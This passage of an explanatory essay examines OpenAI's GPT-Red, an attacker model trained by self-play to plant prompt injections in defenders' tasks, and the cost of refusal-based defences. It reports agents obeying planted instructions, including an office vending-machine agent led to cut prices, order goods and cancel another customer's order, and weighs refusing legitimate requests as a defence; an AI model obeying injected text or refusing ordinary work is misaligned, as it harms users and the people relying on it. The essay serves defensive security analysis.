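4. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
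5. Both models learn from their rewards.

The rules are meant to match what a real attacker could do. GPT-Red may change one search result, email or similar item, or a small number of unimportant files, but not files that carry the user's own authority. It also gets information that most real attackers would lack, usually the user's latest message and sometimes everything the defender did after reading the attack.

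Even here, the rewards are usually not zero-sum. GPT-Red earns its reward if the defender carries out the planted instruction, while the defender must both resist the attack and finish the user's task to earn its own. With rewards of 1 and 0, both get 0 when the defender resists the attack but doesn't finish the task.

| What the defender does | GPT-Red | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the planted instruction and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
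| Ignores the planted instruction but fails the task | 0 | 0 |
| Carries out the planted instruction | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker earned a reward whenever the defender failed, it could win by making the task impossible. Similarly, in AdvGame's example, an attacker with negated rewards could win with gibberish. Wallace and colleagues rule this out in some tasks. For example, when GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the user needs.

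In another set of tasks, GPT-Red plays a user who wants forbidden help, and its reward is directly opposed to the defender's. A judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, while the defender tries to lower it. These tasks most closely resemble misuse, but GPT-Red has had less training on them, so most of the evidence for its success comes from prompt injection.

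### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, since it had no reason to try others as long as those worked. The researchers therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, including some that were very good at resisting particular kinds of attack, so that it had to find each one's weaknesses.

They demonstrated this with nine defenders that did not learn. After training an attacker against all nine, they tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many didn't work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

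Letting the defenders learn also mattered. When only the attacker trained, it did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others. In a separate, smaller experiment, defenders became more robust when they faced a learning attacker than when they faced a fixed one, even one that could test and revise its attacks.

The full training run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. Few developers could afford this, so the results show what self-play can do at a much larger scale than in most published experiments.

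### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by rebuilding the scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in that competition, and about 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. By model, success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

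According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios in the rebuilt version, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, and people found one in 13 percent. Part of the gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single untested attack, and much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

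GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### How robust the defenders became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had already finished training, so GPT-5.6 was not a player in the original game, and no theorem about equilibrium applies to it. The case for the method therefore depends on how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks.

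GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, failed against only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages and files, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI continued the same approach with its next model, and the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell to 0.21 percent, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

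GPT-Red or its relatives supplied attacks for both the training and these tests, so the figures may overstate the defenders' resistance. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on kinds of task left out of its training. In these harder tests, it resisted between just over half and 89 percent of the attacks. When they replayed the human attacks from the competition, none worked, but their writers had no chance to adapt to the new model.

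A model could also become robust by doing less, but OpenAI points out that this would not be useful. It reports that its tests found no loss of ordinary abilities and no general tendency to refuse legitimate requests. Minimax insurance requires the same condition.

A failure rate of 0.21 percent can still matter, because an attacker can plant one piece of text where many agents will read it. If 1,000 agents read it and each had an independent 0.21 percent chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 88 percent. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe test attempts, not the chance of a real breach. The damage from a breach depends on what the agent can do, so TechRepublic recommends that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. A zero-sum game that ends with the model's reply leaves out safeguards like these.

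### When one success is enough

A low average failure rate is little reassurance if a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe. A provider can close a scammer's account and learn from the case, but it can't recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. Faster repair, which deterred the criminal in Majumdar and Chavan's game, wouldn't help either. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic is also unlikely to accept a harmless alternative. In such cases it makes sense to plan for the most capable and determined attacker.

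OpenAI uses a worst-case measure of this kind when it tests its models against jailbreaks that span several messages. In a test of n attempts, a model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. A model that resists 99.9 percent of attempts would pass a test of 1,000 independent attempts only 37 percent of the time.

But even a catastrophe needs someone who is able to cause it. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes three disasters that its cybersecurity safeguards are meant to prevent:

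- an intrusion into industrial control systems
- an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software
- a theft of billions of dollars from international banks

It argues that terrorists, criminals and states with moderate resources all lack some of the skill, equipment, time or money that these would take. For biology, it predicts that an attacker would need repeated help at many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down.

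The risk depends heavily on how many people can try. Suppose each capable attacker has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every safeguard and causing a catastrophe.

| Capable attackers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A model that assumes free attacks and unlimited attacker skill puts every provider in the bottom row. It also leaves out the benefit of identity checks and bans, which can reduce the number of people who get to make a serious attempt.

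OpenAI goes further and argues that if an attacker needs a new jailbreak at every turn of a long hacking task, the effort required rises exponentially. This holds only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If he can retry the failed turn, the extra steps offer little protection, as with the attack that needed five harmful answers.

The argument from skill also weakens as models improve, because the model can supply the skill. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected systems by itself. By September, it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many such systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but a novice who got past them would gain much of the expertise that novices used to lack, which would move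 the provider down the table. The zero-sum model is therefore becoming more accurate for the most dangerous abilities.

### Combining the worst case with ordinary use

A provider can plan for the worst attacker without assuming that everyone is one. Let ε be the share of requests that come from attackers. For each possible defence, let C be the average cost to an ordinary user per request, and let H be the harm per attacker's request if every attacker does as much damage as the defence allows. The provider then chooses the defence that minimises

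(1 − ε)C + εH.

If ε is 1, only the worst-case harm counts, as in a zero-sum game where every player on the other side is an attacker. If ε is 0, only ordinary users count. The next table compares four defences at two values of ε in between, using invented figures.

| Defence | C | H | Total if ε is 1 in 100,000 | Total if ε is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 1,000 | **0.01** | 10 |
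| Light filter | 0.05 | 100 | 0.051 | 1.05 |
| Strict filter | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Refuse everything | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, the provider should answer everything, as if there were no attackers. The light filter is best when the share of requests from attackers is between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 200. At 1 in 100, the provider should use the strict filter, even though it leaves ordinary users substantially worse off. Refusing everything, which is the zero-sum answer here, becomes best only when more than one request in 21 comes from an attacker.

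The same formula shows why the zero-sum model suits prompt injection. Suppose that training a model to ignore planted instructions makes ordinary users worse off by 0.0001 units per task and prevents 1,000 units of harm from each attack. The training is worthwhile if more than about one task in 10 million contains an attack. For a potential catastrophe, C may be large, but H can be so much larger that any realistic ε leads to the same decision. For an ordinary question about chemistry or computer security, C isn't very small and H doesn't far exceed it, so the provider needs a reasonable estimate of ε.

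That estimate is hard to make. OpenAI publishes some rates from simulated use, such as a forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol replies would break its harassment policy. But that rate counts bad replies, so it leaves out malicious requests that the model refuses or that look harmless, and it may include bad replies that nobody wanted. The sample also covers only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, which a careful attacker probably wouldn't do.

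The provider also has to count requests rather than people. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker but sends 1,000 times as many requests as anyone else, about one request in 100 comes from an attacker. That would move the provider from one column of the table to the other. But if the attacker needs all those requests to do the harm once, H per request is much smaller, and counting the full harm for each request would make the provider far too strict.

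Like the base rate, ε may change with the defence, so the provider needs to estimate it for each defence it is considering. If the provider knows enough about the attackers' aims and skills, it can also replace the worst-case H with an average over attacker types, as in the example with novices, criminals and a state group.

A provider that knows nothing about ε might plan for the worst possible value. That value is 1 for every defence except refusing everything, so with the numbers in the table the provider would refuse everything. Even a rough estimate can be enough to avoid this. If the provider knew only that ε was between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 500, the light filter would be the best choice throughout that range.
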